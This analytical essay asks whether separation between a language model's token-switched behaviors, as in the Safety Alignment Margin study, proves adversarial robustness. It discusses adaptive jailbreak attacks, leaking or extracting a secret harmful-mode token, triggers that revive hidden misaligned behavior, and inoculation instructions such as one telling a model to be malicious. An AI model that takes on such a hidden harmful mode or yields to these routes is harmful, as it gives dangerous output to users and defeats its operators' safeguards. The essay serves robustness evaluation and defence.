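# Does Clean Separation Between a Model's Conditioned Behaviors Show Adversarial Robustness?

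## Conditioned behaviors, separation measures and adversarial robustness

A language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can learn several ways of answering the same question. Developers train each one, called a conditioned behavior, to appear when a particular signal is present, and later supply that signal to select it. The signal can be a special token, a tag, an instruction or a hidden trigger.

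When researchers plot the outputs or internal activations of a model with conditioned behaviors, the behaviors can form distinct groups. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (Si, Sun et al., 2025) treats the gap between these groups as evidence that the model is robust. But the gap is measured only on the inputs that researchers sampled, so it doesn't by itself establish adversarial robustness, which depends on the worst input an attacker can find. That conclusion also requires that no input within the attacker's reach can move the model out of the group where it belongs.

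### One question, two answers

Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot, and a customer asks which painkillers are dangerous to take together. With one token in the system prompt (the text an operator places before the conversation), the model lists the combinations to avoid and suggests talking to the pharmacist. With a different token, it declines to answer the same question, worded identically, and gives a phone number. An operator might use the second token only when a filter has flagged the conversation.

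To study this model, a researcher could ask it a thousand questions under each token and record a list of numbers for every run. The numbers might be the logits, which are the raw scores the model gives each possible next word before they become probabilities, or a representation, which is the vector of activations at some layer. The runs under each token form a cloud of points, and separation is how far apart the two clouds are.

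### Measures of separation

The silhouette coefficient compares a point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. Call the mean distance to the other members of its own group *a*, and the mean distance to the members of the nearest other group *b*. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

If a is 0.20 and b is 0.23, then s is 0.03 / 0.23, or 0.13. Scores run from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means that the point is much closer to its own group than to any other, a score near 0 means that it lies on the border between groups, and a negative score means that it is closer to another group than to its own. Researchers usually report the mean over all points. By a common rule of thumb, a mean above 0.7 is strong, above 0.5 is reasonable and above 0.25 is weak. Such values are hard to reach when each point has thousands of coordinates, because distances become more alike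 in high dimensions.

*Some silhouette-based graphics for clustering interpretation* (Trauwaert, Rousseeuw and Kaufman, 1989) describes silhouettes as a graphical display for cluster analysis, based on the ratio between a cluster's tightness and its separation from other clusters. Because the score depends on a ratio, multiplying every distance by ten leaves it unchanged. A safety claim therefore can't use a silhouette as a measure of the absolute distance between two behaviors, let alone of how much rewording would turn one into the other.

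The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) applies where each case has a single score. The score often comes from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's representations to predict a label such as "harmful". AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89.

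The Bhattacharyya distance measures how little two probability distributions overlap. To compute it, one multiplies the two probabilities of each outcome, takes the square root of each product, adds up the roots, and takes the negative natural logarithm of the sum. If a model refuses 90% of the time under one token and 10% under another, the sum is 0.6 and the distance is 0.51. At 99% and 1%, the distance rises to 1.61. The distance is zero for identical distributions and infinite for distributions with no overlap.

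All three measures compare groups, whereas the logit margin describes a single decision. It is the gap between a classifier's highest and second-highest logits, so logits of 7.1 and 4.6 leave a margin of 2.5. An attacker cares about the input margin, the smallest change to the input that changes the decision. Computing the input margin exactly is intractable for a deep network, so the logit margin, which takes little compute, is an appealing substitute. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) work out when the substitution is sound. They call a model margin-consistent if its logit margins rank inputs in the same order as its input margins. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a cutoff on the logit margin to pick out every fragile input, whatever threshold defines fragility. In a model without this property, an input with a large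 logit margin may have a tiny input margin.

### Robust against whom

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use "robustness" for a system's ability to withstand attacks on its security and privacy. They classify attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define a threat model as a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted capabilities. They argue that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either unfalsifiable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could alter the model's weights.

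Research on image classifiers usually limits the attacker to changing each pixel by at most a small number ε (epsilon). Text has no such natural limit. Someone trying to get forbidden instructions out of a chatbot can write anything, as long as the answer is still useful to them, so the limits that matter are access, effort and time. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) therefore describes an attacker by constraints, computational effort and knowledge of the system, which ranges from "white-box" (complete access to the model and its defenses) to "no-box" (neither knowledge nor direct access).

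The budget should also include conversation length. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports searches at 11 and 101 turns. Under persistent pressure, safety fell as conversations grew longer, to as low as 15% at 101 turns, and safety on the first turn did not reliably predict the outcome.

Conditioned behaviors also raise the question of what an attacker knows, because the operator may keep the conditioning signal secret. Carlini and colleagues hold that a defense should survive an attacker who knows how it works, but they allow it a small secret, much as cryptography allows a key. The secret must be easy to replace, and an attacker must be unable to extract it by querying the system. A token trained into a model's weights probably fails the first requirement, since replacing it would ordinarily take new training. Secrecy also guards only against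 an attacker who wants to use the token to switch the model's behavior. Another attacker may persuade the model to misbehave without the token, while the safe behavior is nominally on.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack set is a collection of attack prompts written in advance, without regard to the defense being tested. It takes little effort to run and is repeatable. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defense and keeps adjusting the attack until it succeeds or the budget runs out. Researchers score both by attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of attacked goals) that produce the forbidden behavior according to a stated judge, either a person or another model.

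The choice of attack can change how robust a defense appears. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 defenses, most of them with success rates above 90%. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of these defenses.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports success rates for both fixed and adaptive attacks on the same models. Fixed templates succeeded 12.2% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 62.6% against Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which makes GPT-OSS-20B look about five times as safe. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model, the rates rose to 94% and 100%, and the apparent difference nearly disappeared. After the defensive training named in the title, fixed attacks succeeded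 against GPT-OSS-20B 4.5% of the time and adaptive attacks 1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. An adaptive score therefore can't be calculated by applying a constant correction to a fixed one. The 1% also comes from only one kind of attacker, and a better one may exist.

Comparisons across publications are even less reliable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, does not compare published success rates for multi-turn attacks, because the studies use different forbidden behaviors, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules.

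### An average and a maximum

Write fail(x) for a function that equals 1 if input x produces the forbidden behavior and 0 if it does not. Let D be the distribution from which researchers draw test prompts, and let A be the set of inputs that the threat model lets an attacker use. The two quantities are then

average-case failure = the mean of fail(x), for x drawn from D

worst-case failure = the maximum of fail(x), for x anywhere in A.

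A sample of a few hundred or a few thousand prompts estimates the average well, but it doesn't bound the maximum, which one bad input can raise from 0 to 1. Carlini and colleagues combine the average and the maximum for classifiers. They take the worst change an attacker could choose for each ordinary input within the budget, then average those worst cases over the inputs.

A model might refuse every harmful request unless the prompt contains one odd string of characters. If that string appears in one of every million harmful prompts that researchers sample, the model's average failure rate is one in a million. A test with 1,000 prompts sampled this way would have a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, and a test with a million would still miss the flaw more than a third of the time. But an attacker who has found the string can add it to each request and succeed every time.

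The flaw would barely change separation scores. In a sample of 3,000 points, one point's own silhouette can shift the mean by at most 2/3,000, or about 0.0007, and most samples would not contain that point. If a probe ranked one harmful prompt in a million below every harmless one and ranked all the others correctly, its AUROC would be 0.999999.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, produced this situation in a network trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network classified 20 million new ones without error. A search along the surface of the spheres still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points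 were 1.25 apart. The researchers also started a simpler network at a perfect solution and continued training it. Its average loss, which training minimizes, fell while its worst-case loss rose sharply.

The spheres are a toy problem, but they show that a sample without errors, even a sample of 20 million, does not rule out errors nearby. They do not show that every accurate model has such errors. With unlimited fresh data, the simpler network reached a solution with no errors anywhere, and in fewer than 100 dimensions the search found none.

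Language models choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can cause a failure on one try and not on the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that jailbreak tests often draw a single output per prompt, and that even the hundreds drawn in some other safety evaluations are probably too few. A prompt that causes a failure once in 10,000 tries will usually look safe in either kind of test, but an attacker who can submit it 50,000 times has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one failure.

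Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) take a middle ground between the two quantities in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. They train image classifiers to withstand most changes to an input instead of all of them, and report a better balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy with much less computation. That may be the right target for accidental changes such as blur or typing errors, but it is a weaker defense against an attacker, who looks for the changes the classifier doesn't withstand.

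The extra premise could be that anything an attacker writes will produce representations like those in the sample. It could also be that the model's outputs change too slowly, relative to the gap between groups, for any permitted edit to bridge that gap. Mathematical guarantees based on margins depend on conditions of this second kind. Both premises are claims about unsampled inputs, so neither a silhouette score nor an AUROC tests them.

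### Control, recognition and resistance

Much of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish three claims: that the signal controls the model's behavior, that the model recognizes harmful requests, and that it resists attack.

Control is the easiest to check. Researchers supply each signal many times and count how often the intended behavior follows. Separation between the groups of outputs is also directly relevant here. But control does not require any understanding of harm. A model would have perfect control and widely separated outputs if it refused every request under one token, even questions about the weather, and answered every request, however harmful, under another.

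Recognition concerns information inside the model. If a probe can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones by their representations, those representations contain something correlated with harmfulness, though it may only be a difference in wording. The model also may not act on that information, and could comply with both kinds of request even if its representations separate them perfectly.

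Testing resistance to attack requires a threat model and someone trying to break the system within it. Resistance can also exist without any separation. A program that prints the same apology for every input never gives out a forbidden instruction, even though all its outputs fall on a single point.

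## The Safety Alignment Margin study

Si and colleagues, four researchers at the Beijing company Qiyuan Tech, posted their study in August 2025, and the AAAI conference published it in March 2026. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to switch between constructive, harmful and refusing answers when it receives secret tokens. They named the separation between these kinds of answer the Safety Alignment Margin. They write in their abstract that the margin "provides empirical evidence for the model's safety robustness".

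The study's experiments show good control over the model's behavior and large gains on fixed attack prompts, but they do not link those gains to the margin. A model with no margin scored higher on the same English attack prompts. Because of how the researchers group the answers, an attack can also succeed without lowering the margin.

### Training the three modes

A company may want a helpful assistant for customers, an unrestricted model for attacking its own defenses (red-teaming), and a strict model for conversations that a filter has flagged. Normally it would train a separate model for each purpose, but Si and colleagues put all three behaviors into one set of weights.

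The researchers generated their training data with Qwen3-8B itself, without help from a stronger model. They gave it a written safety policy and a risky prompt, and had it write a constructive answer, a harmful one and a refusal. For a question about making an untraceable weapon, the constructive answer explains that this is illegal, while the harmful one begins to give instructions. The English policy came from AEGIS 2.0, a list of 14 risk categories, and the Chinese one from an official standard for generative AI services. This produced 10,977 English and 16,521 Chinese answers of each kind.

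The researchers then assigned each mode a random string of eight letters and digits, which they call a magic token, and put it in the system prompt. In deployment, the server would add the string out of the user's sight. They mixed the safety data with ordinary conversations and fine-tuned the model in a single round, using the standard loss

L = −Σ log p(answer | prompt, mode).

Minimizing this loss makes each recorded answer more probable, given its prompt and its mode. The model behaves differently in the three modes because each is trained on different answers. But no term in the loss rewards the model for staying in its mode when someone rewrites the prompt to push it out, so any such resistance would have to be a side effect.

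### Computing the margin

To compute the margin, the researchers took 1,000 English jailbreak prompts from S-Eval, a safety benchmark, and ran each one under all three tokens. A classifier they had developed in-house labeled each of the 3,000 finished answers as constructive, harmful or refusing. They also recorded the logits for the first token of each answer, which form a vector z with one number for every entry in the model's vocabulary. They measured the gap between two such vectors by cosine distance,

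d(zᵢ, zⱼ) = 1 − (zᵢ · zⱼ) / (‖zᵢ‖ ‖zⱼ‖),

which depends on the angle between them. The margin (SAM) is the mean silhouette over all the answers, computed from these distances, with the classifier's labels as the groups.

The switchable model's margin was 0.131, meaning that an answer's logits were, very roughly, 13% closer to its own group than to the nearest other group. The unmodified Qwen3-8B had a margin of 0.033. The margin was −0.013 for a model that the researchers fine-tuned on constructive answers and then trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

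The margin of 0.131 is four times the base model's and five times that of one fine-tuned model. The other two baselines have negative margins, so a ratio is meaningless for them. These figures don't support Si and colleagues' description of 0.131 as more than ten times the margin of most baselines.

Grouping answers by label rather than by token is a serious problem for the safety claim. Suppose an attacker finds a wording that turns 500 of the constructive mode's 1,000 answers harmful, and the logits of those answers fall in the middle of the harmful group. The classifier labels them harmful, so they count as well placed. The margin could stay the same, or even rise, while the share of harmful answers in the constructive mode rose from about 3% to more than 50%. If answers were grouped by token, those 500 would have counted as misplaced and lowered the score.

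Grouping by label may also have made the tokens look less effective than they are. On these prompts, roughly 460 of the 3,000 answers were not the kind their token called for. If the first-token logits mainly reflect the token, those answers lowered the margin, and grouping by token would have given a higher one.

The logits come only from the first token, but the label describes the whole answer. In the weapon example, the three answers open with "Creating", "To" and "I", so some of the margin may come from differences in phrasing. The margin also doesn't measure anything after the first token, which is a limitation because safety training can act mainly on the opening of an answer.

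A smaller problem is that cosine distance ignores the length of a logit vector, which affects the model's probabilities. With two possible words, the logit vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a cosine distance of zero, but they give the first word probabilities of 73% and more than 99.99%, respectively.

### Behavior in each mode

The tokens did control the model. Averaged over five English test sets, its answers in each mode were as follows:

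| Mode selected | Constructive answers | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 95.8% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Harmful | 31.8% | 67.8% | 0.4% |
| Refusing | 11.4% | 0.0% | 88.6% |

The harmful mode was the least reliable. On XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, it gave constructive answers half the time, mostly to safe prompts. The figures only partly support the conclusion Si and colleagues draw from this, that the model takes risks only where the context calls for them. The harmful mode gave harmful answers to 71% of the unsafe prompts, or 142 of them. Since half of all 450 answers were harmful, about 83 must have been replies to safe prompts, a third of the safe set.

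On the S-Eval jailbreaks, the share of harmful answers was 3% in the constructive mode, 0% in the refusing mode and 70% in the harmful mode. The researchers computed a single margin, 0.131, from all of these answers together, so it can't measure the resistance of any particular mode. An operator deploying a model to customers needs to know how resistant the mode they will be using is.

### Scores on attack prompts

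For their main results, the researchers use a "constructive safety score", the percentage of available points a model earns. The in-house classifier gives 0 points to a harmful answer, 1 to a refusal and 2 to a safe and useful answer. The score rewards a model for being useful, but it is not an attack success rate. A model that refused everything would score 50, as would one that gave harmful answers half the time and constructive ones the other half.

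On the English S-Eval jailbreaks, the switchable model in its constructive mode scored 95.50, up from 69.05 for the base model. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 75.63. Compared with S-Eval's plain risky prompts, the jailbreaks lowered scores by an average of 21.5% for the open models, but by only 3.8% for the switchable model. These are large improvements for one round of fine-tuning on a small model's own answers.

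They also measured plain safe rates, which count a refusal as safe, for a multi-policy version of the switchable model trained on the English and Chinese data together. In its constructive mode, this model's safe rate was 92.5% on S-Eval jailbreaks and 92.9% on WildJailbreak, another set of attack prompts, compared with 57.6% and 31.2% for the base model. The scoring must have differed from that of the main results, because a model that is unsafe 7.5% of the time can't score above 92.5 on the constructive safety score, and this one scored 94.30. Still, both scoring methods show a large gain.

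All of these prompts are fixed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has no secret modes, did about as well on them, with safe rates of 90.9% and 96.3%. But in the activation-consistency experiments described earlier, an attacker trained against GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 94% of the time. A model can therefore have a safe rate above 90% on prompts like these and still have almost no resistance to an attacker who adapts.

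### Comparing margins with attack scores

The researchers report both a margin and attack scores for five English models, all built on Qwen3-8B:

| Model | Margin | S-Eval jailbreaks | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unchanged | 0.033 | 69.05 | 60.33 |
| Fine-tuned on constructive answers, generated alone | 0.026 | 75.85 | 57.00 |
| Fine-tuned on constructive answers, generated alongside harmful and refusing ones | −0.026 | 91.44 | 77.33 |
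| The same, followed by DPO | −0.013 | 97.75 | 93.17 |
| Switchable model (scores for its constructive mode) | 0.131 | 95.50 | 94.83 |

The DPO model had the highest score on the jailbreaks, the same prompts the researchers used to compute the margins. It should have done badly if a margin were necessary for robustness. Across the five models, the rank correlation between margin and jailbreak score is −0.2. Five models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but there is no sign of a positive one.

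The DPO model's score of 97.75 on 1,000 prompts also means that it lost 45 of the 2,000 available points. A harmful answer loses two points, so the model gave at most 22 harmful answers, compared with about 30 from the switchable model. This difference is small and could reflect errors by the classifier, which agreed with human reviewers on 97.5% of 2,540 answers. It doesn't show that the DPO model is safer. But the switchable model was not clearly ahead, as it should have been if its margin offered much protection.

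On HarmBench, a set of 300 harmful requests, the switchable model scored 94.83 and the DPO model scored 93.17. The gap is ten points out of 600, and ten more refusals by the DPO model than by the switchable model would explain all of it. The switchable model gave almost no harmful answers on this set, but the DPO model may not have given any either.

The Chinese results are better for the switchable approach. On S-Eval's Chinese jailbreaks, the Chinese switchable model scored 94.90 and its DPO counterpart scored 91.80. On an in-house jailbreak set, they scored 90.94 and 86.89. Si and colleagues say the logits follow a similar pattern in Chinese but give no margins for these models. Averaged over the two languages, the switchable models scored 3.5 points lower on S-Eval's jailbreaks than on its plain prompts, and the DPO models scored 3.6 points lower.

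Training on the contrast between good and bad answers may explain the gains better than the margin does. Both the DPO model and the switchable model learned from constructive answers, refusals and harmful answers. For the DPO model, the researchers ranked constructive answers above refusals, and refusals above harmful answers. For the switchable model, they used a token to indicate which kind of answer to give. Both models scored well above the model trained on constructive answers alone, but only one of the two had a large margin.

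The researchers partly concede the point, writing that "a low SAM does not imply poor safety" and that a margin does not naturally apply to models with a single behavior. This leaves the weaker claim that a large margin is sufficient but not necessary for robustness. Testing that claim would require checking whether a range of models with large margins all withstand attack, but the study reports only one such model.

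### Unequal sampling

Si and colleagues computed each baseline's margin from 1,000 answers in its normal mode, but the switchable model's from 3,000 answers in three modes. A model told to behave in three ways will naturally give more varied answers.

With no token, the switchable model's margin was 0.031, almost the same as the base model's 0.033. With a random string in place of the token, it was 0.051. The weights were the same each time, so most of the difference between 0.033 and 0.131 depends on the prompt. A fairer comparison would give the base model three separate plain instructions, to answer constructively, to answer without limits, and to refuse. The researchers knew it could follow such instructions, because that is how they made their training data, but they do not report the margin this would produce.

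The baselines also had lopsided groups. Given its score, the DPO model must have answered at least 955 of the 1,000 jailbreaks constructively, so its margin mostly describes how one large group is positioned relative to a few dozen other answers. In *Silhouettes*, the paper that introduced the measure, Rousseeuw (1987) warned about uneven groups. In one of his examples, seven identical points form one group and a distant outlier forms the other, yet the average silhouette is 0.88. He advised never accepting a high average at face value. The DPO model's low average is no easier to interpret.

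A safer model will usually have groups of more unequal size, because it gives fewer harmful answers. A model that gave only constructive answers would have a single group, so its silhouette score would be undefined.

### Is 0.131 a large margin?

A silhouette score of 0.131 is very low by the usual rule of thumb. Leonard Kaufman and Peter Rousseeuw proposed that rule in 1990, according to the programming tutorial site Baeldung. In the version on Hyperskill, another teaching site, a score below 0.26 means there is no structure at all.

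However, the scale is a poor fit for data with so many dimensions, so that is not a fair reason to dismiss the margin. Suppose two round clouds of points in 1,000 dimensions have centers 25 units apart, and each coordinate varies around its cloud's center with a standard deviation of 1. The straight-line distance between two points is typically √2,000, or 44.7, if they are in the same cloud and √(2,000 + 625), or 51.2, if they are in different clouds. The silhouette is then 1 − 44.7/51.2, or about 0.13. But a flat boundary halfway between the clouds would be 12.5 standard deviations from each center and would sort practically every point correctly. In two dimensions, round clouds with the same score would overlap heavily.

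So the switchable model's groups may be quite distinct, as they appear to be in the researchers' two-dimensional plot of the logits. The plot uses principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest, including much of the scatter that lowers a silhouette score. But the groups would be far apart only relative to the variation in the sample, and an attacker is not limited to that variation.

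Kaufman and Rousseeuw also meant their scale for the best grouping that a clustering algorithm can find in a dataset. The Safety Alignment Margin takes its groups from an outside classifier that doesn't use the logits, and the researchers compare scores across models whose logits have different geometries. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, examine both departures in biology, where researchers use silhouettes to judge methods for merging data from different experiments. The score favors compact, round groups, but groups defined by outside labels can have any shape. In the paper's simulations, radically different arrangements of points could have identical scores.

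Rautenstrauch and Ohler found the problem in real data too. On a set of bone marrow cells, the silhouette for cell types was almost the same for uncorrected and partly corrected data. But on an atlas of breast tissue with well-separated cell types, the silhouette ranked the methods as expected. Nobody appears to have run a similar check on language model logits, so the warning applies to them only by analogy. It is still a reason to distrust small differences between models, such as 0.033 versus −0.013.

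### Attacks the researchers did not try

The study comes closest to attacking the switch itself when it tests the model with wrong or missing tokens. On the English S-Eval jailbreaks, the multi-policy model scored 94.30 with the correct token for the constructive mode, 83.35 with a random string and 87.40 with no system prompt. Si and colleagues conclude that the model falls back to a safe mode, which they say it inherited from Qwen3-8B.

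The fallback is useful because the model would not start giving harmful answers to everyone if a software fault dropped the token. But inheritance can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B scored only 69.05 on the same prompts. Fine-tuning must have improved the default behavior as well. It apparently did so without increasing separation, since the English switchable model, run without a token, had a margin within 0.002 of the base model's. This comparison is only suggestive because the margin and the attack score come from two versions of the switchable model, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the margin produces the safety.

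A random string is also a weak stand-in for an attacker. There are about 2.8 trillion strings of eight lowercase letters and digits, so an attacker is unlikely to guess the right one. An attacker is more likely to learn the token from an employee, from a leaked configuration file, or by getting the model to reveal its system prompt. The researchers did not test whether users could extract the token, or whether it would still work if a user typed it into an ordinary message.

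The results do show the risk if the token leaks. With the harmful token in the system prompt, the model gave harmful answers to 87% of HarmBench requests and 70% of the S-Eval jailbreaks. In the constructive mode, the figures were 0% and 3%. Better separation between the modes would make a leak worse, because an attacker with the token could get harmful answers more reliably.

An attacker might not need the token to trigger the harmful mode. The behavior is stored in the model's weights, and training linked it to the token. Other text might also trigger it, such as a message written in the style of the harmful answers or one that describes an assistant without restrictions. Si and colleagues criticize earlier ways of controlling models as "easily broken by adversarial rephrasing", but they did not test their own method against adversarially rephrased prompts.

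The Safety Alignment Margin study included no adaptive attacks. It did not use the model's replies, logits or weights to improve prompts, and it did not test sustained pressure over a long conversation. The high scores may hold up or collapse under adaptive attack, and a silhouette computed from fixed prompts can't help predict which.

Outsiders can't attack the original model to find out, because Si and colleagues withheld it over the risks of its harmful mode. They instead released TinyR1-Safety-8B, a related model that has no harmful mode and switches modes in response to plain-text instructions. Their public repository includes sample data and the code for training and for computing the margin, so another team could build a similar model and attack it.

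## Models trained to switch behavior on tags, tokens or hidden triggers

Si and colleagues tested their switchable model with the right token, a random string and no token. Other researchers have trained models to switch behavior in response to a tag, an instruction or a hidden phrase, and several have also tested signals between or outside the trained ones, such as altered passwords and paraphrased instructions. Some models kept their behaviors separate under every such signal the researchers tried. Others did almost perfectly in ordinary tests but misbehaved when a harmless prompt resembled their training data. Good behavior under the exact signals did not show which models would leak, or produce a conditioned behavior without its proper signal.

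### Switches that the operator controls

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained models to refuse dangerous biology questions unless a special token comes just before the answer. They call the method Token Inoculation. They first continued training Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on biology papers, placing the token before the roughly 40% of sentences that a scoring rule rated as hazardous. They then fine-tuned it on 2,000 hazardous questions paired with the token and an answer, and on 500 of the same questions paired with a refusal and no token. The operator withholds the token from public users.

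The two behaviors were almost completely separate. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, the original model scored 79.2% and the new one scored 17.9% without the token. In a second test, which used a chat format, the new model scored 10.1% without the token, because it refused most of the questions. It scored 80.4% with the token, so the training had hidden the dangerous knowledge without removing it.

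The model's representations separated hazardous from ordinary questions much less clearly than its outputs did. Lee and colleagues plotted its internal state just before each answer, using the two directions in which the data varied most. In that plot, 43% of the questions from an ordinary virology test fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous questions. Yet the model refused only 33 of the 166 virology questions, compared with 97 for a model that had learned refusals alone. It refused selectively even though the two groups overlapped, at least in those two dimensions.

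Lee and colleagues also tried the most obvious attack, in which a user types the token into the question. The Qwen model's refusal rate on hazardous questions rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. Llama 3.1-8B refused 99.9% of the hazardous questions, but also 99.2% of general-knowledge questions, of which it normally refused 0.5%. In fine-tuning, the token had always come directly before an answer, so a token inside the user's question was a new condition. The failure was on the safe side, but it could not have been predicted from the two trained conditions.

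The researchers assume an attacker sees only a hosted model's outputs and logits, and they report no adaptive attack even within that limit. They did put a version of the model that writes out its answers through an extra round of refusal training on jailbreak prompts. Its accuracy on hazardous questions fell to 1.3% without the token but was still 43.6% with it, about the same as the original model's 42.7%.

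*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the switch outside the model's weights. The researchers left two Llama models unchanged and learned a few artificial input vectors, called control tokens, for each of five topics an operator might want to block for minors, such as alcohol and betting. When the operator places a topic's tokens before a request, the model should refuse the request if it is about that topic. With five tokens per topic, the models refused 99.3% to 100% of the requests they were supposed to refuse, and 1.8% to 8.4% of those they were supposed to answer.

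These figures depend on training the tokens in combination. When Peng and colleagues trained each topic's tokens separately and then activated two topics at once, correct refusals fell to around 50%, and with three topics to around 33%. Those are the rates one would expect if only one topic's tokens took effect. Testing each topic's tokens alone would have missed the problem. The researchers did not test whether a user could get past an active token by rewording a request.

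A model can carry behavior from one mode into another even when the user supplies the right signal. Many recent models have a "think" mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and a "no-think" mode for short, direct answers. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 11,394 tokens in think mode and 4,062 in no-think mode, according to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025). The second figure is much lower, but still long for a direct answer. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the no-think mode of released models as a softened form of thinking, and finds that changes to training alone do not fully separate the two modes.

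Later training can also move the boundary between modes. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examines models that improved after reinforcement learning in no-think mode alone. Much of the improvement came from thinking that had spread into that mode. The paper measures this spread in both the models' representations and their text. A separation score may therefore be out of date after further training.

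### Leakage under inexact signals

Much of the evidence on inexact signals comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. One remedy, inoculation prompting, is to put an instruction that asks for the bad behavior, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", before the bad training examples and leave it out in deployment. The model learns to associate the behavior with the instruction, so the instruction becomes a conditioning signal.

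Prompts other than the one used in training can also trigger the conditioned behavior. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that models they had inoculated during training on insecure code were still broadly misaligned when given the prompt "You write secure code".

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, measured such leaks under several remedies. In some experiments they mixed the bad data with harmless data or trained on harmless data afterwards. In others, the training prompts gave a legitimate reason for the bad behavior. They then asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a cue that recalled the training data. The rates of misaligned answers were as follows:

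| Model and training | Cue | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with ordinary chat | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Answer as a Python string | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | The answer is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Answer as a Python string | Near zero | 0.4% |

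The cue can be an ordinary topic of conversation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

Models with the same training can also leak at very different rates. Researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-4.1, differing only in random seed, on data that induces the persona of Adolf Hitler, using the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then tested the copies on questions that included a formatting request from the training data. With no system prompt, seven of the ten gave their name as Hitler at most 1% of the time. With the inoculation instruction, the rate was close to 100%. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never claimed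 to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. Testing only with the exact instruction and with no system prompt would have missed most of this variation.

The conditioning held better in other experiments. With a different inoculation instruction, about well-known people of the 20th century, the persona returned only under prompts very close to the original. After GPT-4.1 was trained on false trivia answers it had written itself, prompts with similar wording or the opposite meaning produced no misaligned answers, though the exact instruction still produced them 11.6% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on the insecure code for teaching, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time when told that the answer was for a class.

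Distances between representations can help predict which other prompts will elicit a conditioned behavior. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated Qwen2.5 models while training them on harmful advice. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation instruction. For a range of other prompts, the researchers compared the model's representation just before it answered with its average representation of the training examples. Prompts with closer representations produced more misaligned answers, with a mean rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the prompts.

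This is good evidence that geometry matters, but it concerns the position of each prompt rather than a sample average. Kwon and colleagues chose their prompts by hand and did not search for the one closest to the training examples. They also used the layer with the highest correlation, which may make the method look somewhat better than it is.

### Signals that users cannot type

An inoculation instruction is ordinary English, so a user can type it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tried to narrow the trigger by adding clean examples under varied harmless prompts, which reduced leakage in all six of their setups. They then added a password to the instruction and tested the models with nine wrong passwords and three altered versions of the right one. Even the most effective of these produced much less bad behavior than the correct password, but they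 did not search systematically for prompts that would get around it. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tried password-locking on other models and found that variants of the password did bring the behavior back.

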